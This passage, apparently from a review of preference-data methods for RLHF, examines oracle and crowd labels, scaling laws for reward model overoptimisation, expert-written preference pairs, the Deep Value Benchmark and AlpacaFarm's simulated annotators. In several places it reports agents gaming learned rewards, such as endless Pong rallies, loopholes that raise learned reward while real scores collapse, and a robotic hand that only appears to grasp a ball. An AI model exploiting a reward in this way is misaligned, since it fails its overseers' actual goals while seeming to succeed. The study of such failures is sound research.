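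In the first round the agents had not received any feedback, so the crowd and the oracle labelled identical clips. Only the crowd declared ties, which accounts for part of the mismatch.

Agreement between crowd and oracle labels poorly predicted how similar the resulting agents' returns would be. After one round of feedback and brief training, running had the lowest label agreement but the smallest difference in returns (1.01 for the crowd, 0.96 for the oracle), while walking had the highest agreement and the largest difference (0.87 and 0.69). Agents trained from crowd labels had higher returns on all three tasks at this stage, possibly because the crowd's ties stopped the reward model from learning preferences between equally bad clips.

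The agents diverged after the last round. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the agent once its behaviour was close to the target. However, people agreed with one another more by then: Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. They may have consistently favoured something the true reward did not score highly. Selecting pairs with high agreement did not help in a test on first-round data. The 100 pairs with the most agreement produced worse agents than 100 random pairs for standing and walking, and about the same for running.

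The paper warns that final performance may not generalise to human labels, but concludes that its results justify using oracles to develop methods and to test which of their parts matter. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study compared single labels and learning curves but trained only one preference-learning method, so it can't show whether two methods would rank in the same order with oracle labels as with human labels. The ten runs with crowd labels also drew on the same pool of answers, so they give an idea of how much training varies but not of how much the results would change with a new crowd.

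### A reward model in the role of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how far a language model can optimise a learned reward before its answers get worse. Doing this with people would have taken a great many labels, because the effects are small and a curve needs many measurements. They used a gold reward model instead:

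1. They took the reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth.
2. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
3. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher score always won. This produced 100,000 labelled pairs, of which the researchers held back 10% for testing.
4. They trained smaller reward models on the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
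5. They optimised a language model against each learned reward model and used the gold model to score its answers along the way. The gold scores had no influence on the optimisation.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(p/p₀) over the optimised model's responses, with p and p₀ as in the DPO formula.

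One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the learned reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence then depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

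Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to each method's results separately. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means a greater loss later. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain is then d − 0.2d², which peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 2.5² = 6.25, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n ≈ 1,400. With 16 responses, the gain is about 0.99, or nearly 80% of the maximum. With 60,000 responses, it has fallen back to about 1.16, even though the selected response is still the one with the highest score from the learned reward model.

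For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, which are again invented values, d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse, so KL can't be used to compare the two methods. The formula is inaccurate very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

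Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Gold scores peaked higher with larger learned reward models, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The usual safeguard, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, only had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL, although the researchers suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

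### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training pairs. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the learned reward isn't enough to explain the decline. If the learned reward were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking the responses it scored highest would still improve quality, but by less than expected.

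An example in their appendix illustrates both the decline and a weakness of the setup. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, the learned reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the right answer, though most people would surely disagree with that ranking. Averages over many prompts are much less noisy than a single riddle, but they are still based on the gold model's scores, which can differ from human judgements.

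### What could carry over to people

The existence of a peak is the finding most likely to hold for human judgements, because its explanation doesn't depend on who supplied the labels. Any reward model trained on a limited set of responses can go wrong on unfamiliar ones. Similar failures occur when the true reward is a game score or a check for correct answers instead of another reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all their oracle labels at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of the nine games, the new agents found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the real score collapsed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) marked answers to a coding benchmark as right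 or wrong and found that many reward models overoptimised with no more than 32 responses to choose from. Overoptimisation also appears with simulated annotators.

The general shape of the curve, a quick early gain that slows and then reverses, may carry over as well. The position of the peak is less likely to, because it depends on α and β, which the experiment measures for one gold model and its perfectly consistent labels. A modest error in one of these constants is enough to make the peak useless for deciding when to stop. In the example above, changing β from 0.2 to 0.25 would move the peak from about 1,400 responses to about 150, and changing it to 0.15 would move the peak to about 180,000.

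The constants would probably differ for people. Human annotators often disagree, as OpenAI's contractors did, and noisier labels give a less accurate reward model. The gold and learned models are also built alike, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may prevent their results from transferring. If both models overrate potholes, the gold score keeps rising when human approval would not. Both problems would put the peak earlier for people than for the gold model. The experiment also doesn't account for the fact that human labels don't always reflect what people intend. In one well-known case, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

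Label noise can change which remedies for overoptimisation appear to work, so an experiment with only clean labels can make a method look safer than it is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five reward models on the same data and combined their scores. Averaging the scores prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, worked in both cases.

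Randomly flipped labels are still a crude imitation of human judgement. If annotators all valued hitting the ball over scoring, as in Pong, five reward models trained on their labels would likely learn the same mistake. The models would then disagree little, so the penalty would have little effect.

### Tests since 2025

Recent work has done more to improve the gold-model experiment than to check its results against human judgements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cites the cost of human analysis as its reason for using a gold model, and acknowledges that human preferences vary more than a model's. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains its gold model on votes for human-written Reddit stories. Its gold and learned models belong to the same family, and the paper acknowledges that part of the measured advantage could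 come from this similarity rather than from anything people would prefer.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far optimisation should go for a given amount of data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the KL divergence allowed. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, more optimisation brings little benefit and risks harm. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify raising the KL limit by only about 2.3. The paper also proves an upper limit of the same form for a simplified model in which labels follow a single hidden score, either exactly or through Bradley–Terry. That proof could apply to human labels only to the extent that one score describes what everyone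 wants.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) ran the closest test against human judgements in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used texts, including summaries and machine translations, that several people had rated. In most tests, they optimised for one person's rating and treated the other raters' judgements as the truth. In another, they optimised for a score from the language model GPT-4o. They simulated optimisation by giving more weight to high-scoring texts, without generating new ones.

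Their formula for the gain in human ratings is A√KL + B × KL. When B is negative, this is the same as Gao's best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than with A alone. The match with Gao's formula is weaker support than it looks, because Choi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, almost any score and any measure of quality will follow this form near the starting point. They checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, while picking the better of two responses gives 0.19 and the peak in the worked example is at 6.25. They also trained a language model with DPO, which achieved about half the gain expected from the simulated optimisation, but a reward model scored that experiment.

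None of these studies asked people to judge answers from both sides of a peak, though doing so for a single reward model would not be especially expensive. If people preferred the answers at the peak to heavily optimised ones 52% of the time, it would take about 2,400 independent judgements for a 95% confidence interval to just exclude 50%. At the *Hitchhiker's Guide*'s estimate of $2 to $5 per comparison, that would cost roughly $5,000 to $12,000. A full set of curves would need many batches of this size for each reward model, but a developer who just wants to know whether a particular model has gone too far needs only one batch.

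## Preference pairs constructed by experts

Researchers often write preference data themselves, or recruit specialists to write it, when they study questions such as whether a model has learned to be honest or only to sound blunt. Oracles and gold reward models don't help much with these questions, because an oracle needs a reward that a program can compute and a gold reward model learns its standard from earlier human labels. The term "expert data" covers three different arrangements, and the experts decide much more in some than in others.

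| What the experts do | What they control | What the data assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write both responses and set the label | The difference between the responses, and which response wins | Readers and models notice the intended difference, and the responses resemble those the model will produce |
| Label responses they did not write | The label only | The experts apply the right standard, and training picks up the feature they judged from pairs that differ in many ways |
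| Write principles from which a model derives the labels | The rule only | The model reads the rule as the experts meant it |

Suppose a doctor helps to build preference data about painkillers. She might write two answers that differ only in the dose they recommend, so that a model trained on the pair has little else to learn from it. She might instead compare two answers from a chatbot, but the one with the right dose may also be longer and warmer, in which case her label rewards length and warmth too. Or she might write the principle "An answer should state the maximum daily dose" and use a language model to apply it. The language model can label 100,000 pairs using that one sentence, but some labels will depend on whether it classifies phrases like "follow the packet" as stating a dose.

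In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses using a list of written principles, called a constitution, and its choices serve as labels. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. According to *C3AI* (2025), earlier work found that a few general principles about the good of humanity produce a fairly harmless assistant, while specific principles give finer control. *C3AI* also notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model follows each principle in its constitution, so a list that is easy to read may still be a poor guide to what the model learned.

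### Building a controlled pair

In a controlled pair, the responses differ in one intended respect and match in everything else that might affect the label. For example, a team that wants to teach a model to give honest feedback might use a prompt in which a user asks whether the first chapter of a novel is ready to send to literary agents. The second half of the chapter repeats the first. The preferred response is, "The opening scene works, but the second half repeats it. I would cut that before you send it." The rejected response is, "The opening scene works, and the second half builds on it. I would send it as it is." Both have 18 words and the same opening and tone.

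This pair is still flawed because the honest response is also the critical one, so a model could learn to prefer criticism. The team therefore also needs prompts with strong chapters, where the honest response gives praise and the dishonest one finds fault, because only a balanced set of pairs can separate honesty from criticism.

Length and style need similar treatment. Writing hundreds of pairs with identical word counts is hard, so the team can make the honest response longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, and do the same for formality or bullet points. Some readers favour whichever response comes first, so the team can randomise the order when a person or a model reads both together. Order doesn't affect the DPO loss, because it scores each response separately.

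The team also needs test cases in which the intended feature conflicts with a superficial one. Suppose the balancing goes wrong and the honest response is longer in 80% of the training pairs. A model that has learned only to prefer longer responses will score 80% on test pairs with the same mix, which looks like a respectable result for honesty. It will score zero on pairs where the honest response is always shorter. A model that has learned to prefer honesty will do well on both sets of test pairs.

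Finally, people who did not write the pairs should try to find the intended difference in each pair. This recognition check can catch pairs whose point is clear only to their writers.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately ties an intended feature to a superficial one to test which a model follows, whereas most researchers try to keep the two apart during training. The intended features are 11 "deep values", which people endorse on reflection, such as honesty, justice and respect for tradition. These are paired with 20 "shallow preferences", which people just happen to have, such as formal versus informal address.

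In one example, a user chooses between AI agents for legal work. Over several choices, the user always picks an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. These choices fit equally well with the user caring about avoiding harm or liking frequent updates. The test question then offers one agent that avoids harm but rarely gives updates and another that corrects errors and gives frequent updates. The model's prediction of which agent the user will pick shows whether the model has followed the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (frequent updates).

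A language model wrote the scenarios from templates, covering eight fields including healthcare, finance and education. The team built 400 combinations of two values, two features and a field. For each combination, a model received 5, 20 or 40 past choices, then one test question with its options in random order. The past choices appeared only in the prompt, so no model's weights changed.

Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers and followed the value in 30% of them. A model indifferent between value and feature would follow the value 50% of the time. The rate ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. More examples didn't help, which makes sense because each one was equally ambiguous. Respect for tradition was the only value that models followed about half the time. All nine models date from early 2025 or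 before, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to current models' behavior.

It is also unclear what rate a model should achieve. If a user's past choices fit both explanations perfectly, neither prediction is wrong, and the result shows which explanation a model uses by default. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and they call the complete overlap a worst case. When they tried to remove the ambiguity by telling models to go by the user's underlying values, the rate rose only to 33%. Asking models to write a short rationale first lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because the rationales often mentioned the surface features.

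The construction of the pairs may explain part of this. The instructions for writing the scenarios banned naming the value but not the surface feature, so the text often describes the feature almost literally ("frequent updates") and only hints at the value. In the legal test question, the agent meant to represent correcting past errors works by "identifying and resolving any potential communication errors", which sounds a lot like avoiding harm. A model could pick this agent because of the updates, or because it interpreted the value differently from the researchers. The researchers balanced which option came first, but a fair comparison also requires the two features to be about equally noticeable. Raters could score how obvious each feature is, and the researchers could then match them.

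The benchmark is still a useful warning to anyone who collects preference data. If the responses that express a value also share a style, a model can't learn from the labels whether people wanted the value or the style. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether fine-tuning leads to the same reliance on style.

### What a recognition check establishes

Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited 20 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific to check the scenarios. In each of ten trials, participants read that a user ranked one value above another, such as avoiding harm above correcting errors, and predicted which of two unlabelled options the user would choose. They picked the option built around the preferred value in 182 of 200 trials (91%), were wrong in 15, and were unsure in three.

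Participants in the check judged which option an imaginary user would choose, not which they preferred themselves. Someone who would much rather have an agent that corrects errors should still pick the harm-avoiding option when the user described in the trial wants it. The 91% is therefore compatible with any split in the 20 participants' own preferences. It shows that readers can usually find the intended difference between the options, and an experiment on how models generalise needs the check to establish only that. The result is weaker evidence that values plausibly guide such choices, which the check also aimed to confirm, because a practice trial had already explained why the user would choose according to the value.

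In another check, 21 people read descriptions of both the value and the surface feature and matched them to the options. They were right in 205 of 210 trials, but this is weaker evidence about the values because a participant could answer correctly by finding the agent with frequent updates and ignoring the value.

A third group of 28 people rated whether each contrast was a matter of deep values or shallow preferences. Excluding midpoint ratings, they agreed with the authors 70% of the time across all the candidates and 91% of the time for the 20 features in the benchmark. The second figure is higher partly because the authors had used the same ratings to discard features that people found deep.

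None of these groups took the swapped test that the models took, so it is unknown how often people who saw the same past choices would follow the value. That rate could be 90% or 40%, and it would be the natural baseline for the models' 30%. The two checks on the scenarios also covered only 50 combinations, which the team generated before the main batch of 32,000 scenarios.

Some studies use even less human input. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o assigned a central value to each Reddit post about an everyday quarrel, and two annotators rated how reasonable each assignment was on a five-point scale. The average for 290 posts was 4.10. But a post can involve several values, so an annotator might have found two or three different assignments equally reasonable. Asking annotators to name the value before they saw the model's answer would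 have been a harder test.

### Training on one value at a time

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied what else changes when a model learns a single value. Writing pairs by hand is too slow for a study of dozens of values, so they started from expert principles and used a language model to find pairs that matched them.

The principles came from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, which other researchers had divided into 211 statements. A language model removed statements that were vague, that couldn't be observed in a single exchange, or whose opposite a model would refuse to write. The team then removed a few more and merged duplicates by hand, which left 66 values. They include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary padding and refusing to help anyone get around constitutional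 limits on power. The filter excluded most absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping with biological weapons, so the results apply to values for which a model will write both a response that satisfies the value and one that violates it.

The team took 334,610 pairs from six public preference datasets and ignored their original labels. For each value, it asked Qwen-3.6-27B which response better followed that value, with "A", "B" and "NA" as the possible answers. It kept a pair for that value if the probabilities of "A" and "B" differed by at least 0.5. This left enough pairs to give 49 of the values 4,000 each. The team trained four base models on each of these sets with DPO. It also trained them on model-written example answers for each value, to check that the findings did not depend on one kind of data.

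The evaluation used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. The score for each value is the change after training divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model acted on a value 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it gained 30 of a possible 60 points, for a score of 0.5. If the rate fell from 40% to 30%, the model lost 10 of a possible 40 points and scored −0.25.

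Training moved models towards the chosen value, with average scores between 0.26 and 0.42 depending on the base model and method, but it also shifted other values. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average score was 0.33 for the trained value, and the average size of the shift in the others was 0.18. Some of that spread is expected, because honest feedback on a novel and honesty about uncomfortable truths overlap. Some may come from the pairs, which were ordinary responses from existing datasets. They were chosen because they differed on one value, but they could also differ in other ways.

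Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects before training. They tested whether training on one value had a larger effect on the values most similar to it. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it processed responses that supported or opposed each value was a much better predictor. The best of these measures reached 0.45. Any measure that treats the effect of value X on value Y as equal to that of Y on X could reach at most about 0.89.

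Similarity between values inside the model also correlated with robustness. The team trained one model separately on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into the conversation. Models trained on sets of similar values were more likely to return to their values afterwards (a correlation of 0.43).

Experts who write principles may therefore have little indication from the wording of what else a model will learn from the resulting labels. However, the study compared only automated measures, and an expert in the field might have predicted the side effects better than a comparison of descriptions did.

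The same Qwen model labelled the pairs, wrote the test scenarios and judged the results. If its labels misapplied the constitution's term "condescending", the trained model would have learned that error and still received a high score. The predictions about which values move together might still hold, but a claim that the trained models follow Anthropic's principles as Anthropic meant them would be wrong. A recognition check on a few hundred of the labels would be an easy way to test that claim.

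### Principles from the public

Anthropic's staff could have written different principles, and members of the public might have written others. In an early test of how much this matters, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from 1,002 adults in the United States and used them to train a model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had produced poor data in a pilot.

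Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

To choose among the statements, they divided the voters into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Suppose the larger group has twice as many members as the smaller, and a statement is supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller. Overall support is 80%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, so this statement would fail. Because either group can block a statement, the scoring is stricter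 than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A minority that the two-way split doesn't pick out has no such protection.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They trained one model on each constitution. The two performed equally well in language, mathematics, and helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model with public principles showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the subject positively where the other model refused to answer.

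Equal scores in mathematics are weak evidence that the public and the developer want the same things, because few principles in either list would affect arithmetic. The difference in bias is more interesting, but its cause is uncertain because the two constitutions differed in form as well as content. The researchers merged repeated ideas in the public list, whereas Anthropic's list repeated some ideas and used the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles. Their project showed that a developer can train a usable model on principles from the public, but it did not measure how far the public and the experts disagree.

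### Public judgements and the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to measuring that disagreement. It compared participants' rankings, from the collection that later became CoVal, with rankings based on OpenAI's Model Spec, a document written by the company's staff that describes how its models should behave. Participants did not read the Spec, but a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read it and ranked the same four responses to each prompt.

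People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high for sections on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around limits on speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If a developer's staff wrote preference pairs about admitting uncertainty, the public would probably label most of them the same way, but there is much less reason to assume this for pairs about erotica or conspiracy theories.

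The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the text leaves a lot open to interpretation. The model was also trained on human preference data before it was given the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the document. OpenAI researchers chose the prompts, looking for cases where people might reasonably differ. This could make agreement lower than in everyday use, but the prompts would not cover issues the researchers hadn't thought of.

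OpenAI changed parts of the Spec in response, postponed other proposals and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's later account, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it is still investing in.

### Arguments for and against expert data

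Researchers usually prefer experts for their competence. A pharmacist will notice a dangerous dose that most annotators would miss. Careful readers can also find things in people's answers that software overlooks. When OpenAI looked for patterns in its participants' explanations, a researcher inferred that they would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But expert labels are easiest to defend when the disagreement is about facts, because knowing the facts does not settle how to weigh them. An oncologist can estimate how many months a treatment is likely to add, but the patient is better placed to judge whether those months are worth the side effects.

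Experts can also write pairs of responses that differ in only one way, which ordinary responses rarely do. This is the best reason to use expert-written pairs in a mechanism experiment, provided someone checks them for other differences. The legal scenario in the Deep Value Benchmark shows how easy it is to introduce a second difference by accident, even after thinking hard about how to control the first.

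Another reason to use experts is that some questions are hard to judge. OpenAI's participants judged between five and 20 conversations each, one at a time. They might approve of a permissive answer about erotica without considering children's safety, or of a persuasive political message without considering the effect of millions of copies. Company reviewers considered these risks. But the participants had little time and no briefing, so the comparison reflects the survey's design as much as the public's judgement. OpenAI concludes that it needs methods that give people more context and time to deliberate.

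Critics of expert-constructed data point first to the experts' blind spots. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That made sense for a chatbot, but the statement would be relevant to an AI agent that could report a crime by email. Defenders can reply that public datasets have blind spots too, since researchers choose the prompts, write the opening statements and decide what to delete. A small pilot with open questions also catches the most common omissions. If 5% of people would raise a certain point, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 randomly chosen people will mention it. For a point that only 0.5% would raise, a 95% chance requires about 600 people.

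Expert wording can also be so unlike real conversation that models don't carry over what they learn from it. Nie and colleagues wrote first-person survey-style statements, including one about setting high standards and working hard to reach them. They had a language model write the opposite of each statement, then used DPO to train models to favour the opposites, one value at a time. They then tested whether the models' verdicts on the Reddit quarrels moved in the expected direction. The average shifts for the three models were 1%, −4% and 0%. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because training the same models to give the original statements low ratings shifted their verdicts by 5%, 11% and 19%. Still, training on statements about actions carried over more reliably than training on statements about restraint or deference, and verdicts involving conformity moved slightly the wrong way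 in all three models. Researchers can guard against this by testing on text that nobody wrote for the experiment, as Nie and colleagues did.

The most serious objection to expert pairs is that they contain no evidence of how anyone else would judge the responses. Better writing cannot fix this. A recognition check cannot either, because a person can identify the honest response to the would-be novelist and still prefer the flattering one. The missing evidence does not matter in a mechanism experiment, or when a developer only wants to extend its own policy. But a developer that claims its model reflects the public's views on conspiracy theories or erotica has to ask the public, and OpenAI found its own document least reliable as a guide on those subjects.

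## Language models as simulated annotators

Expert-constructed pairs can't show how other people would judge the responses, so researchers often try to predict those judgements with a simulated annotator, a language model prompted to choose as a person would. They can use its labels to compare training methods or to train a model that people will use. The best-known early test of simulated annotators found that labels that suited one of these purposes were poor for the other.

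### The AlpacaFarm experiment

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator for researchers who can't afford human labels for every experiment. They would develop a training method with simulated labels, then retrain the model on human labels before deploying it. The stated goal was to compare methods, not to train a good model on simulated data. The simulator would be considered successful if methods trained and judged in simulation ranked in the same order as they did when trained and judged with people.

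The team started with LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators labelled the pairs separately, and the team trained models on each set of labels. The team scored each model by how often its answers to 805 new instructions were preferred to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

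The simulator had 13 annotators, each a different prompt to an OpenAI model. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. The prompts varied in format and in the examples they included, and one instructed GPT-4 to prefer long answers while another instructed it to prefer short ones. For training, but not for evaluation, the team also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. They did this by choosing half the labels at random, which made those labels wrong half the time, so the models had to judge only the other half of the pairs. A thousand training labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

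Dubois and colleagues selected crowdworkers who tended to agree with them, so the workers were not a neutral sample of human opinion. They tested 34 candidates on 25 pairs for which most of the paper's five student authors agreed on the answer, and hired the 16 who matched the authors more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, and deleted that person's labels. The decision was understandable because a 50% match rate suggests random clicking, but removing people who disagree with GPT-4 also makes its choices look more like human ones.

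### How closely the simulator matched people

Without the random flips, the simulated annotators matched the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and a fourth crowdworker matched it on 66%. How good 65% is depends on why people disagree. Suppose every pair has a more popular response, which each person picks 74% of the time. One person would then match a majority of three about 66% of the time, but an annotator that always picked the popular response would match it 83% of the time, so the simulator would have a lot of room to improve. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on a third of the pairs and picks at random on the rest. Then no annotator could expect to match the majority more than about 67% of the time.

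Simulated and human judgements agreed much more closely on rankings. Dubois and colleagues list win rates from both for ten systems, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Four of the ten were existing models that the team had not trained. These included the original LLaMA 7B, which won 11% of comparisons in simulation and 7% with people, and GPT-4, which won 79% in simulation and 70% with people. Almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above LLaMA 7B.

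Without the four existing models, the correlation is 0.94 and rests on six systems. Two of the six had only imitated example answers, so just four had learned from preference pairs. Those four finished in the same order in simulation and with people:

1. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF
2. Best-of-n sampling with 1,024 responses
3. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on the winners of best-of-n sampling
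4. Fine-tuning on the preferred response from each pair

Four methods have 24 possible orders, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The team also left two other methods out of the human evaluation because they had done poorly during development, which relied on simulated labels. If the simulated labels underrated a method that people would have liked, the human evaluation could not have revealed the error.

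Effect sizes matched less consistently. PPO improved on its starting model by 10 points in simulation and 11 with people. Fine-tuning on preferred responses made almost no difference in simulation but lowered the score by six points with people. The team also settled on a KL penalty ten times larger for human labels than for simulated ones, so training settings did not carry over. A researcher can use such a simulator to shortlist methods, but still has to tune the chosen method on human data.

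### Why the cleaner labels gave worse advice

When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the pool of simulated annotators, its labels agreed with people's about as well as the pool's did, or slightly better, and were much more consistent. The table compares the three sources of training labels. Variability is how often a label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The last column gives the win rate, as judged by people, of a model trained with PPO using each source's labels.

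| Training labels | Variability | Overoptimisation | Win rate with human judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The noisy simulator reproduced this pattern, but with the single GPT-4 prompt there was no decline. A researcher relying on that prompt would have optimised for too long and might also have chosen the wrong method, because the prompt made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO. With human labels, PPO won 55%, and best-of-n sampling won 51% with either 16 or 1,024 responses to choose from.

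Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which is easier to exploit. In another test, with best-of-n sampling, randomly flipping labels accounted for most of the effect. There was no decline with the 13 annotators when the flips were removed, but there was a decline with the single GPT-4 prompt when the team flipped some of its labels.

The simulator's decline does not independently confirm the human one, however, because the team tuned the simulator to produce it. The team tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that led to overoptimisation. Later work, including the experiments by Coste and colleagues and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), has used the 25% rate as a stand-in for human noise.

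Even if 25% is about the right amount of noise, uniform flips distribute it wrongly, because they reverse a quarter of both the easy pairs and the close ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversals are rare when one response is much better and common when the two are close. Aouad and colleagues generated their noisy labels with this model, and 33.6% of them differed from the clean labels. That is more noise than in AlpacaFarm, but it falls mostly on pairs where the choice matters least.

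The ranking of the two simulated sources reversed when the aim was a model for people to use. The model trained with the more faithful simulator won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% of the model it started from, while the model trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%. Random flips make the simulator more realistic but damage the reward model, so a developer who only wants a good model has no reason to add them.

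Human labels still did best, at 55%. With 805 instructions per model, the seven-point gap between the simulated sources is about three standard errors, and the five-point gap between GPT-4 and human labels is about two. These calculations treat the results as independent and ignore variation between training runs. The ranking is plausible, but the sizes of the gaps are specific to one 7-billion-parameter model and the annotators used in 2023.

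### An unresolved conflict with gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even with labels from a gold reward model that always preferred the higher-scoring response. They had tried drawing labels at random according to the scores, but stopped because the results were noisier. AlpacaFarm, however, seems to show that overoptimisation needs noisy labels. The amount of training data can't explain this conflict. Gao and colleagues used up to 90,000 comparisons and found that more data reduced overoptimisation, so AlpacaFarm's 10,000 should have made it more likely.

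The size of the reward models may be part of the answer. AlpacaFarm's reward model had 7 billion parameters, as many as the language model it was used to train. The reward models in the gold-model experiment had at most 3 billion, and the larger ones reached higher peaks. AlpacaFarm may also have stopped too early to see a decline. Choosing from 1,024 responses gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, whereas Gao and colleagues went to about 10. With clean labels and a large reward model, the peak could lie beyond the range AlpacaFarm tested.

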